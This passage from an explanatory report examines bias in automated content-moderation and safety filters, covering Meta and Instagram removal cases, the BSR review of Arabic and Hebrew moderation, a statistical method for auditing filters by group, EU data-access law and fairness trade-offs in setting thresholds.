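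Instagram doesn't show whether the company or the user took a picture down, so these figures don't refute the complaint either. People who post fitness portraits may delete or hide their own pictures more often than others do. The study would have found the same totals if Instagram had removed 5% of the pictures of overweight women and 1% of those of underweight women, and the women themselves had taken down 6.4% and 23.1%. Witt and colleagues also suggest that pictures of thin women may reach more people and so attract more reports.

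The method is weakest at detecting the removals a classifier is most likely to make, because a filter can act within seconds of an upload and the software never collected pictures blocked before its next visit. The same study would work better on YouTube, which shows visitors whether the uploader or the company removed a video.

In the best-known dispute of this kind, in 2020, Instagram repeatedly removed photographs of Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a Black plus-size model, who was covering her bare breasts with her arms. Supporters campaigned under the hashtag #IWantToSeeNyome, and in October Instagram changed its rules, which had banned pictures of people squeezing their breasts, to allow hugging, cupping or holding them. Arms wrapped around large breasts press into them more visibly, so the old rule probably affected plus-size women more even when moderators applied it correctly. A matched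 test would be needed to find out whether a classifier also scored her pictures higher than a thin white model's.

### What users say happened to them

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 American adults whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down their content or their account "for reasons you disagreed with". The researchers recruited extra participants from ethnic minorities, transgender and non-binary people, other LGBTQ people and conservatives.

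| Participants | Had content removed | Had an account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 29% | 12% |
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

Black participants were also more likely than white participants to have lost an account (16% vs. 10%). The difference in content removals between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

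A second survey asked people from these three groups about posts they had lost. Of 66 transgender participants, 14 said a site had removed their posts as adult content, though the researchers judged that the posts followed its rules. One such post was a Tumblr selfie showing the person's taped chest. Of 70 conservatives, 2 described such a removal, but 14 reported losing posts that the researchers considered clear misinformation. Of 100 Black participants, 11 reported losing posts about racism or racial justice. Similar removal rates, like similar flag rates, can therefore include different proportions of right and wrong decisions.

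Haimson and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check these reports against the platforms' records. They judged the posts from participants' descriptions, and their question counted only removals that participants disagreed with. That wording can create a gap between groups by itself, since a group more inclined to dispute the rules will report more removals.

Differences in how often people post can also create a gap, and the statistical model did not adjust for them. If a filter wrongly removes one post in 500, regardless of who wrote it, a person who posts 50 times a year has a 10% chance of losing at least one, and a person who posts 200 times has a 33% chance. That 23-point difference is slightly larger than the gap between transgender and cisgender participants. Transgender people often rely on online communities for support and may post more, though the survey didn't measure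 it.

Even a truthful account of a removal may be weak evidence of bias. One transgender participant reported that a site had flagged videos of their cats as sexual, but a classifier would presumably make the same mistake with any cat owner's videos. Participants also couldn't see whether a machine was involved. They thought the platform itself had made 68% of the content removals, and they blamed volunteer moderators or administrators for about 23%.

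A company can measure its automatic removals separately, and Facebook once did. Haimson and colleagues cite press reports that its researchers tested a proposed automated system for Instagram in 2019 and found that it would disable Black users' accounts 50% more often than white users'. Managers halted the research, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. This is a rare figure for an automated system alone, though it is still only a flag rate.

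### Breast cancer pictures

An appeal can sometimes establish what removed a post. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, can question the company about individual cases. Meta must follow the board's rulings on posts but only has to respond to its wider recommendations.

Many of the Oversight Board's cases concern nudity, which platforms find relatively easy to detect automatically. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2018 that it was easier to build AI to detect a nipple than to detect hate speech, as Euronews (2023) reported. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram for a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered nipples, which the company's rules allowed for this purpose. According to the Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2021), a classifier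 found and removed the post without human involvement after failing to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on the image. Facebook, as Meta was then called, restored the post in December, after the month-long campaign had ended.

The company confirmed that the removal was automatic and wrong, so this case is firm evidence that a classifier caused the harm. The unequal effect on women came from combining the classifier with a rule that bans images of women's nipples, with exceptions, but doesn't ban images of men's. Only pictures of women therefore depend on the classifier recognising an exception.

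Meta says it improved its detection of text about breast cancer in July 2021. In one 30-day period in 2023, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, the system sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that it would have removed before the change. This figure doesn't measure how many of those posts were harmless, or how many awareness posts the system still removed.

The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 posts that Meta removed in October and November 2024, from users in 11 countries. Six were illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four accompanied accounts of living with the disease. Meta restored all 15 once the Board raised them. It is unclear from the decision whether a classifier or a person removed each post, and an error rate can't be calculated from 15 successful appeals alone.

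In 2021 the Board had recommended that Meta measure that rate by continually checking a statistically representative sample of automatic removals for mistakes. The Board considers that Meta never addressed this recommendation. Meta also declined to guarantee that a person would review every appeal against an automatic nudity removal, saying that reviewers already handle most of them except when capacity is short.

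### When a person makes the final decision

The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) examines two posts by an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. Both pictures showed a bare chest with the nipples covered, and the captions discussed one partner's upcoming chest surgery and a fundraiser to pay for it.

An automatic system first rated the 2021 post as unlikely to break the rules. Three users then reported it, and moderators left it up. After a fourth report, another moderator removed it. Automatic systems sent the 2022 post to moderators three times. The moderators left it up the first two times, but a moderator removed it the third time.

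Both moderators cited the rule against sexual solicitation, not the one on nudity. Meta's internal guidance defined an "offer" so broadly that a link to a fundraising page could count as one. Meta called both removals errors, but couldn't explain the moderators' reasoning or identify every policy its automatic systems had been enforcing.

A person made the final decision on each post, but a classifier can still increase wrongful removals by repeatedly sending a post for review. If each moderator has an independent 10% chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, the chance of removal is 10% after one review and 27% after three. A classifier that flags one group's pictures more often would therefore cause that group to lose more posts, even if the moderators treated everyone alike. User reports have the same effect, so people who attract hostile reports also lose more posts.

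The Board cites Haimson and colleagues, Witt and colleagues, and two reports by the online newsletter Salty as finding that enforcement errors disproportionately affect women and LGBTQI+ people. It discloses that one of its members co-wrote one of the studies. The Board's summary overstates the findings of Witt and colleagues' Instagram count, which did not compare women with men and could not distinguish Instagram's removals from users' own deletions. Salty (2021) does conclude that Instagram's removals sexualise and police marginalised people's bodies.

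The Board recommended replacing the nudity policy with criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender. Meta welcomed the decision and promised to review the recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Facebook and Instagram might revamp their nudity policies*. In 2025 Meta's policy still counted uncovered female nipples as nudity, with some listed exceptions.

Meta's rule against showing women's nipples can burden a group even when everyone applies it accurately. Meta's *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) describes two Instagram posts that the company removed because they showed bare-breasted women of the Himba people of Namibia in traditional dress. One was a video of a bare-chested Himba man dancing in front of the women, and only the women's nipples broke the rule. The Oversight Board ordered Meta to restore both posts in June 2025, and its *Images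 of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* calls the ban's effect on people who share such pictures disproportionate.

The Board let a Brazilian political party keep a post with Yanomami women, but ordered Meta to remove a German newspaper's post about a Mayan village because the woman pictured apparently belonged to an Ethiopian people. A nudity score can't distinguish between these two cases. Meta already had an internal exception, which staff could apply only when a post was referred to them. It said it would explore publishing more about the exception. The Oversight Board's *Ban on Showing Indigenous Nudity Disproportionately Limits Expression* suggests that ordinary moderators could use hashtags or cultural symbols to decide which posts to refer.

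### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

The same questions arise about how filters for violence and threats treat different languages. In May 2021, protests over evictions in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, and civil society groups accused Meta of restricting Palestinian speech. The Oversight Board asked for an outside review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which examined internal data and individual cases and interviewed staff and users.

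BSR's September 2022 report found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content relative to the number of users. Meta's systems also proactively detected potentially violating posts at significantly higher rates in Arabic, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up, partly because there was no Hebrew classifier and partly because Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the preceding weeks. A platform can thus treat two groups unequally by running a filter on only one group's posts, even if the filter itself is not skewed.

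BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, because it is less common than other dialects and because the classifiers were trained on the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood the dialect. This resembles the problem with labels for African American English, but BSR offered the explanation as a possible cause for Meta to investigate and published no error rates by dialect.

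Several other causes had nothing to do with a classifier:

- American law restricts support for designated terrorist organisations, and Meta's policy on dangerous organisations reflects this. Hamas governed Gaza, so ordinary political discussion there was more likely to break the policy, and violations carried heavy penalties.
- An employee of a contractor added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, from search results.
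- The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers who knew the languages.

Users also complained that fewer people saw their posts. Possible explanations included account penalties, a temporary limit on all repeatedly reshared content and a worldwide Instagram fault. The drop in views in the Guardian's LinkedIn test also had several possible explanations.

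BSR found no intentional bias but several instances of what it called unintentional bias, which is close to disparate impact. It also warned that there was no "ground truth" for how much content Meta should have removed, because nobody had data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. Wrongful removals per user is also a flawed measure, because it rises with the number of posts each person writes about the conflict, even if the false positive rate stays the same. The review is strong evidence that Arabic speakers bore a heavier burden, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

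According to Sissons (2022), in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Meta initially accepted 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and part of four others, and promised to study six more. In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 as fully implemented. Meta was already doing four of these before the review, and it also counts a recommendation as "complete" if it committed to implementing only part of it and did so.

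In November 2024, Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritises it for moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no figures. In January 2025, it said its automatic systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and that it would generally wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones. Automatic detection therefore continues for the policy that BSR found most likely to affect Palestinians, while removals under many other rules depend more on whom other users report.

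BSR found that Meta could not say whether antisemitic content had increased in May 2021, because the company recorded the severity of hate speech but not its target. BSR proposed tracking how much content attacks people for specific characteristics, such as antisemitic, Islamophobic or homophobic posts. Meta dropped the proposal, citing limited resources and other priorities.

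## How to audit a safety filter for group skew

BSR could not work out how much of the gap between Arabic and Hebrew posts came from Meta's classifiers, partly because nobody had recorded how often posts in each language broke the rules. An auditor who plans the test in advance can collect that information. For example, a photo-sharing service that wants to know whether its nudity filter wrongly flags women more often than men can record how often photos of each group break its rules.

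### 1. Fix the decision, the layer and the threshold

The auditor first writes down which decision to test. A filter might send a picture to a moderator at a score of 0.6 and delete it at 0.9, and the gap between women and men can differ between those two decisions. The auditor should also record the threshold, the classifier's version and the written policy, because the results are out of date once any of them changes.

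If several filters act on the same item, an auditor with access should test them one at a time. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* tested seven image generators with every external filter switched off, then added an NSFW classifier in a separate run. On 30 prompts built to produce unsafe pictures, the share of unsafe pictures from ByteDance's Bagel model fell from 47.3% to 26.7%. Running this comparison separately for pictures of women and of men would show how much each filter adds to a gap between the two groups.

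### 2. Choose the groups and label them

For a nudity filter, the obvious attributes to compare are sex, skin tone, age, body size and dress. Combinations matter too, since a filter can have acceptable error rates for women and for Black people and still do badly on Black women.

A classifier's only input is the picture, so testing it requires labels for how people look to others. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a public test set from Meta, provides such labels for 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs. Its annotators recorded "perceived gender presentation", because nobody can determine a person's gender from a picture. They could also answer that they were unable to tell. The set has no race labels, partly because race is hard to see and a wrong label can distress people.

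Self-described identity matters more when an audit measures what happens to users. An annotator may not know that the man in a bare-chested photograph is transgender, but the filter may have removed his post for that reason.

Auditors mostly use one of two skin-tone scales. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, and dermatologists use it to estimate how easily skin burns. The Monk scale has ten tones and was made for image software. Gustafson and colleagues chose the Monk scale for their dataset because the Fitzpatrick scale varies too little among darker tones and other researchers had found it unreliable for labelling pictures. Three annotators each picked at least two neighbouring tones. Lighting changes how skin looks, and an annotator's own skin tone can affect the judgement, so the dataset keeps the spread of their answers.

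Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, prefer the Fitzpatrick skin-type scale to the Monk scale. They argue that Fitzpatrick has a precise medical definition, while Monk's many shades make it hard to separate groups. But their three non-expert annotators rarely all agreed on whether a face was Fitzpatrick type III or IV, so the researchers had to merge the two types.

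A reasonable compromise is to record Monk tones and merge them into three bands for the main comparison, as long as the auditor sets the bands before seeing any results. Neither scale measures ethnicity, and Gustafson and colleagues warn against using skin tone as a substitute for it.

FACET also labels headscarves, so auditors could use it for the missing test of religious dress. It has no label for body size, and Gustafson and colleagues criticise an older dataset's "chubby" label as subjective and potentially harmful. A published scale of reference photographs, like the one in Witt and colleagues' Instagram study, is easier to defend than a label of that kind.

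Labelling thousands of people by hand is expensive. Lafargue and colleagues trained a neural network to do it, using hand-labelled faces and a measure called the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

L* is the lightness of the skin pixels, from 0 to 100, and b* is how yellow or blue they are. Skin with L* = 70 and b* = 15 has an angle of 53 degrees. If the same person steps into the shade and L* drops to 55, the angle falls to 18 degrees, which suggests a much darker skin type. Lafargue and colleagues adapted standard statistical tests to allow for the network's errors.

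No such test can fully correct for labelling errors that depend on whether the filter flags an image. Suppose a filter flags 100 of 1,000 images of women and 20 of 1,000 images of men, and the labelling software mislabels 400 of the unflagged women as men. The measured flag rates would be 16.7% for women and 1.4% for men, instead of 10% and 2%. This could happen if the filter and the labelling software both build on CLIP. An auditor should therefore avoid labelling software that shares components with the filter, and check a sample of its labels by hand in every group.

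### 3. Collect natural items and matched pairs

An audit needs natural test items, drawn from what the filter handles in use, to measure the burden on people, and matched pairs to help find the cause of that burden.

Harmful pictures are rare, so labelling a random sample wastes most of the effort. An auditor with access to the service's logs can sample flagged and unflagged pictures separately and scale the results up. Suppose the filter checked 1,000,000 pictures of women in a month and flagged 20,000. People label 1,000 of the flagged pictures and find 400 harmless, then label 2,000 unflagged ones and find 10 harmful. That scales up to 8,000 wrongful flags and about 4,900 missed harms, so the false positive rate is about 0.8% and the false negative rate about 29%. The false negative rate is based on only 10 missed pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 43%.

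An auditor testing a filter on generated pictures also has to count who appears in them, because the generator affects the flag rates. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, sexual prompts that didn't specify anyone's sex produced women in 80% of Bagel's pictures and 18% of those from Janus Pro, a DeepSeek model.

Image editors have made it easier to create matched pairs of photographs. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,510 pairs in which one picture is harmful and the other lacks only the harmful feature. The team started with the harmful picture because usually a single detail, such as blood or a weapon, made it harmful. A language model wrote an instruction to remove that detail, and an image editor carried it out. A vision-language model then answered about five yes-or-no questions to check that the detail was gone and the rest was unchanged. This check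 rejected 72% of the edits and people rejected 23% of the remainder, so about one edit in five survived.

Helbling and colleagues gave eight general-purpose models the written policy and asked them to judge each picture. Accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 73.0% and averaged about three points lower than on unpaired pictures from the same source. The most common error was passing both pictures in a pair. GPT-4o caught 39.2% of the harmful pictures, and its reported precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

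SafetyPairs changes the harm and keeps the person the same. An audit for skew also has to change the person, which gives sets of four pictures: a woman holding a phone, the same woman holding a gun, and a man in the same scene holding each object. The phone pictures measure wrongful flags and the gun pictures measure missed harms. All four should go through the image editor, or the filter might react to traces of editing that appear in only some of them.

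### 4. Work out how many items are needed

A small test can miss a real gap. The standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of items needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a gap that exists, at 80%. Telling a false positive rate of 2% from one of 4% requires 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 harmless items per group.

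Intersections multiply this number. Two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic categories make 30 groups, the division Rastogi and colleagues used for their raters.

| Rates to tell apart | Items per group | Two groups | 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags, 2% and 10% | 135 | 270 | 4,050 |
| Wrongful flags, 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 2,280 | 34,200 |
| Wrongful flags, 2% and 3% | 3,825 | 7,650 | 114,750 |
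| Missed harms, 10% and 15% | 685 | 1,370 | 20,550 |

The last row counts harmful items, which are much harder to collect.

An audit with matched pairs usually needs fewer items, because only the pairs in which the filter treats the two versions differently provide information about the gap. Suppose the filter flags only the woman in 2.5% of pairs, only the man in 0.5% and both in 1.5%. The rates are again 4% for women and 2% for men, but about 590 pairs are enough to detect the gap.

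Ten pictures from one prompt resemble each other, so they give the auditor less information than ten pictures from different prompts. If the correlation between their results is 0.2, the auditor needs 2.8 times as many pictures, or about 3,200 per group instead of 1,140.

### 5. Get independent labels of harm and check the judge

Labelers shouldn't see the filter's decisions. They should come from more than one group, because small panels of similar people miss some kinds of harm. If the policy treats women's bodies differently from men's, they should label everything a second time under a definition that treats both the same.

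Auditors with tens of thousands of pictures often label them with another classifier, which they then have to test against human labels. In the 400-image check for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, the two annotators agreed well (a chance-corrected score of 0.786). Stable Diffusion's safety checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%. Even the best of the three disagreed with the annotators on about one image in nine, and that many errors could easily hide a gap of two percentage points between groups.

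The choice of judge also changed some of the study's results. With OpenAI's service as the judge, all five of the newer multimodal models generated more unsafe images than either of two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a set of long, detailed prompts. With Unsafe Diffusion as the judge, one of the five, Janus, generated fewer than either version (31.3%, against 38.3% and 33.7%). The paper nevertheless calls the two sets of results consistent.

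In a group audit, the judge's error rate in each group matters more than its overall agreement. Suppose a filter treats two groups identically, catching 90% of harmful pictures and wrongly flagging 2% of harmless ones, and each group has 1,000 pictures, 100 of them harmful. The judge labels group A perfectly but mistakes 30 of group B's harmful pictures for harmless ones. The filter correctly flagged 27 of those 30, but the audit counts them as false positives. Group B's measured false positive rate becomes 45 out of 930, or 4.8%, compared with 2.0% for group A.

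A sample of 400 is enough to estimate the judge's overall agreement to within about three points, but if it is split across eight groups of 50, the estimate for each group is accurate only to within about nine points.

### 6. Measure both kinds of error, with their uncertainty

Suppose the photo service tests 1,140 harmless pictures of each sex, and the filter flags 23 of the men and 46 of the women, for measured rates of 2.0% and 4.0%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, is 1.4% to 3.0% for men and 3.0% to 5.3% for women. For the gap between the two rates, it is 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The filter almost certainly flags women more often, but the true ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be as low as 1.2 or as high as 3.3.

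When a filter flags none of n items, the confidence interval for its true flag rate still extends to about 3/n. In Leu and colleagues' audit, LAION's detector flagged none of the 223 pictures of people over 65, so its true flag rate for that group could be as high as about 1.3%.

Comparing many groups produces false alarms. Thirty groups make 435 pairs, and at the 5% level about 22 of them would look significantly different even if the filter treated everyone alike. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 435 comparisons, telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes about 3,200 items per group instead of 1,140. Comparing every group with one reference group takes only 29 comparisons, which lowers the requirement to about 2,300 items per group.

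The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences the auditor reports. It works well for a first search across many groups, as long as the auditor then confirms the largest gaps on new items.

### 7. Sweep the threshold

The audit should also calculate both error rates at other thresholds, because the gap between groups depends on which threshold the service uses. In this hypothetical example, harmless pictures of women score slightly higher than harmless pictures of men, and harmful pictures of both sexes score the same.

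| Threshold | Harmless pictures of men flagged | Harmless pictures of women flagged | Gap (points) | Ratio | Harmful pictures missed, both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.7% | 11.5% | 4.8 | 1.7 | 6.7% |
| Medium | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 15.9% |
| High | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 30.9% |

Raising the filter's threshold shrinks the percentage-point gap between groups' flag rates but increases the ratio between them. A company that wants to show progress can choose whichever measure improved, so the audit should include both.

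A sweep also shows whether a better threshold exists. Helbling and colleagues ran one on several open models to test whether poorly chosen thresholds explained the models' low accuracy on the picture pairs. The paired pictures were generally harder to classify at every threshold, so changing the threshold would not have fixed the problem.

### 8. Repeat after every update

Companies change their filters without telling anyone, and an audit describes only the version it tested. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, which repeats the same audit every two weeks. It sends 3,121 Wikipedia texts on 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and records which texts the service flags or the chat models refuse to repeat.

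Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more texts about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai, Lurie and colleagues note that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills at about the same time, but they treat such coincidences as leads to investigate.

Some of these changes may rest on small counts. The 52 categories contain about 60 texts each, so at these rates a typical category has at most two or three refusals per round, and a few extra can look like a policy change. An auditor can run the full set several times in the first week to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed. A test at the 5% level will raise about one false alarm per comparison over a year of fortnightly rounds.

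Neutral encyclopedia text is good for detecting changes but too mild to measure group skew. Auditors could test matched pairs of prompts or pictures on the same schedule. Keeping some pairs private would be wise, since a developer could train on a published set.

### Material, products and data that auditors can't freely use

Measuring missed harms requires harmful material, some of which is illegal to possess. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material unless a defence under national law applies. Its preamble lists testing compliance with the ban as an example of a legitimate use. Because the defence depends on each country's law, an auditor needs legal clearance before asking a generator for such pictures. Most auditors will have to ask an authorised organisation to run the test and report only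 error counts by sex, age and skin tone.

The same regulation bans systems that generate realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. Its preamble counts exposed female breasts as intimate parts but doesn't mention men's chests, so an audit using that definition would miss the same skew as an audit using SafeVision's definition.

Legal material can also hurt the people who label it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues cite research on contract workers who suffered from repeated exposure to disturbing content while helping to train moderation systems. Blurred previews, short sessions and the right to skip items reduce exposure, but skipping can bias the sample if pictures of one group are more upsetting than the rest.

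Outsiders testing a closed product don't receive the filter's scores, so they can't compare results at different thresholds. They can approximate this with a graded series of requests or edited pictures, for example from a winter coat to a swimsuit, and note where the product starts refusing for women and for men.

### EU rules as of December 2026

In principle, researchers in Europe can get some of the missing information. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. These companies must assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to non-discrimination, and outside auditors examine their safeguards. In August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules as a search engine, along with Reddit and Roblox as platforms, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Bruns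 (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference that the law has no category for very large AI services. Image generators outside the designated services are not subject to these duties.

Companies were publishing their 2026 assessments and audits at the end of the year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of these documents that Tech Policy Press has built. The library makes it easier to check whether a company reports errors by group, which the DSA doesn't require. The DSA requires very large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, but this doesn't cover Arabic, dialects or groups depicted in images.

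Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to both public and internal company data. For public data, according to the European Commission (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status. Before the DSA, researchers depended on what companies volunteered, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán (2025). Companies must now publish catalogues of the data they hold, but under the European Union's detailed rules on access, the catalogues need not be complete and don't limit what researchers may request. A researcher could therefore ask for classifier scores that a catalogue omits.

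The second route has been slow. According to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria, including proof of the researchers' independence and data security. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 but had obtained no data. The European Commission met with the companies on 19 May to help launch the first requests, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

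Companies auditing their own filters face a different restriction, because EU data protection law gives special protection to data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which an audit may need. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, process this data to find bias. A new regulation extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems, which would include most safety filters. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

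The permission applies only if the company shows that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, so it may have to try generated pictures first. It must also restrict access, record its reasons and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It may not share the data with any other party, which makes it hard to give the labels to an outside auditor. Independent researchers who neither provide nor deploy the system need another legal basis. The regulation also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

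A platform that identifies systemic risks will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The EU is still negotiating wider changes to data protection law that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. EU governments agreed on their own position only on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

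## Weighing wrongful flags against missed harms

An audit measures how often a company's filter makes each kind of mistake for each group, but where to set the threshold also depends on how many wrongful flags the company would accept to prevent one missed harm.

### The cost of a threshold

A simple formula gives the average cost of a filter's mistakes per item checked:

cost = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × cost of a wrongful flag + base rate × false negative rate × cost of a missed harm

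The best threshold has the lowest weighted total of wrongful flags and missed harms. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical filter from the threshold sweep, which scores harmless pictures of women slightly higher than harmless pictures of men. The company checks 10,000 pictures of each sex, of which 200 are harmful, and considers one missed harm as bad as eight wrongful flags.

| Threshold | Wrongful flags, men | Wrongful flags, women | Missed harms, each sex | Cost, men | Cost, women | Total cost |
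|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 657 | 1,127 | 13 | 761 | 1,231 | 1,992 |
| Medium | 225 | 441 | 32 | 481 | 697 | 1,178 |
| High | 59 | 137 | 62 | 555 | 633 | 1,188 |

The medium threshold gives the lowest weighted total of wrongful flags and missed harms overall, but it wrongly flags about twice as many pictures of women as of men. For pictures of women alone, the high threshold would give a lower total. Because the formula ignores which group the errors affect, a company can minimise the total in good faith and still apply a stricter filter to pictures of women than those pictures call for.

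Which threshold has the lowest weighted error total depends heavily on the inputs. If only 50 pictures in each set were harmful, it would be the high threshold for both sexes. If the company considered a missed harm as bad as 50 wrongful flags, it would be the low threshold for both.

The rule is simpler when scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the pictures with a score of 0.3 really are harmful. The filter should then flag a picture when its score is above this value:

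threshold = cost of a wrongful flag / (cost of a wrongful flag + cost of a missed harm)

If a missed harm is eight times as bad as a wrongful flag, a filter should flag content when the probability of harm is above 1/9, or about 11%. A company has to check calibration separately for each group, because a score can be right on average and still overstate the risk of content depicting women.

### Why fairness measures conflict

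In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Among people who were not arrested again, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed how this can happen, and the same reasoning applies to a safety filter. Out of all items, the share that is harmful and flagged is the base rate times the true positive rate (the share of harmful items caught). The share that is harmless and flagged is (1 − base rate) times the false positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, and solving for the false positive rate gives:

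false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

If a filter catches 90% of harmful pictures in two groups and has 80% precision in both, its false positive rate depends on how common harmful pictures are in each group. With a base rate of 2% in the first group and 10% in the second, the false positive rates have to be about 0.5% and 2.5%. Out of 10,000 pictures in each group, the filter wrongly flags 45 in the first and 225 in the second.

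*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated in every group, the average score for harmless items is the same across groups, and so is the average score for harmful items. A system can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

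### When base rates excuse a gap

Companies can use this result to explain away almost any gap, but it applies only if the base rates differ according to labels that don't come from the filter. A company that estimates base rates from its own flags will find more apparent harm in whichever group it over-flags. The policy can also create the difference in base rates. If only women's nipples count as nudity, pictures of women have a higher base rate by definition, and using the formula to explain the gap makes a policy choice look like a fact about the pictures.

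A difference in base rates can explain a gap in false positive rates only if it is large enough. If a filter has the same precision for two groups and catches the same share of harmful pictures in each, the ratio of the false positive rates equals the ratio of the odds that a picture is harmful. In one of the collections that Leu and colleagues used, LAION's detector flagged harmless pictures of women about 28 times as often as harmless pictures of men. If 2% of the pictures of men were harmful, about 36% of the pictures of women would have to be harmful for base rates alone to explain that gap.

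Even a gap of the right size is unavoidable only if a company insists on equal precision. In the example above, a filter could instead catch 90% of harmful pictures and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless ones in both groups. Precision would then be about 80% in the first group and 96% in the second. Precision matters most to the moderators who review the flags, while the owner of a harmless picture cares about the chance of losing it, which is the false positive rate. Equal false positive rates therefore seem the better goal for a filter that removes posts.

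A group with more harmful pictures usually also has more pictures that are hard to judge, so keeping its false positive rate low means letting more of the harmful ones through.

The hardest case is a matched pair, meaning two pictures that are the same except that they show people from different groups. Suppose both have features that are four times as common in harmful pictures as in harmless ones. The chance that a picture is harmful is then about 8% if its group has a base rate of 2%, and about 31% if the base rate is 10%. With a threshold of 11%, the policy that minimizes the weighted total of wrongful flags and missed harms removes the second picture and keeps the first. Harmless people then have their pictures removed because of what others in their group post. A base rate can explain why one group has more wrongful flags in total, but it's a poor reason to treat matching pictures differently.

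### The Grok undressing scandal

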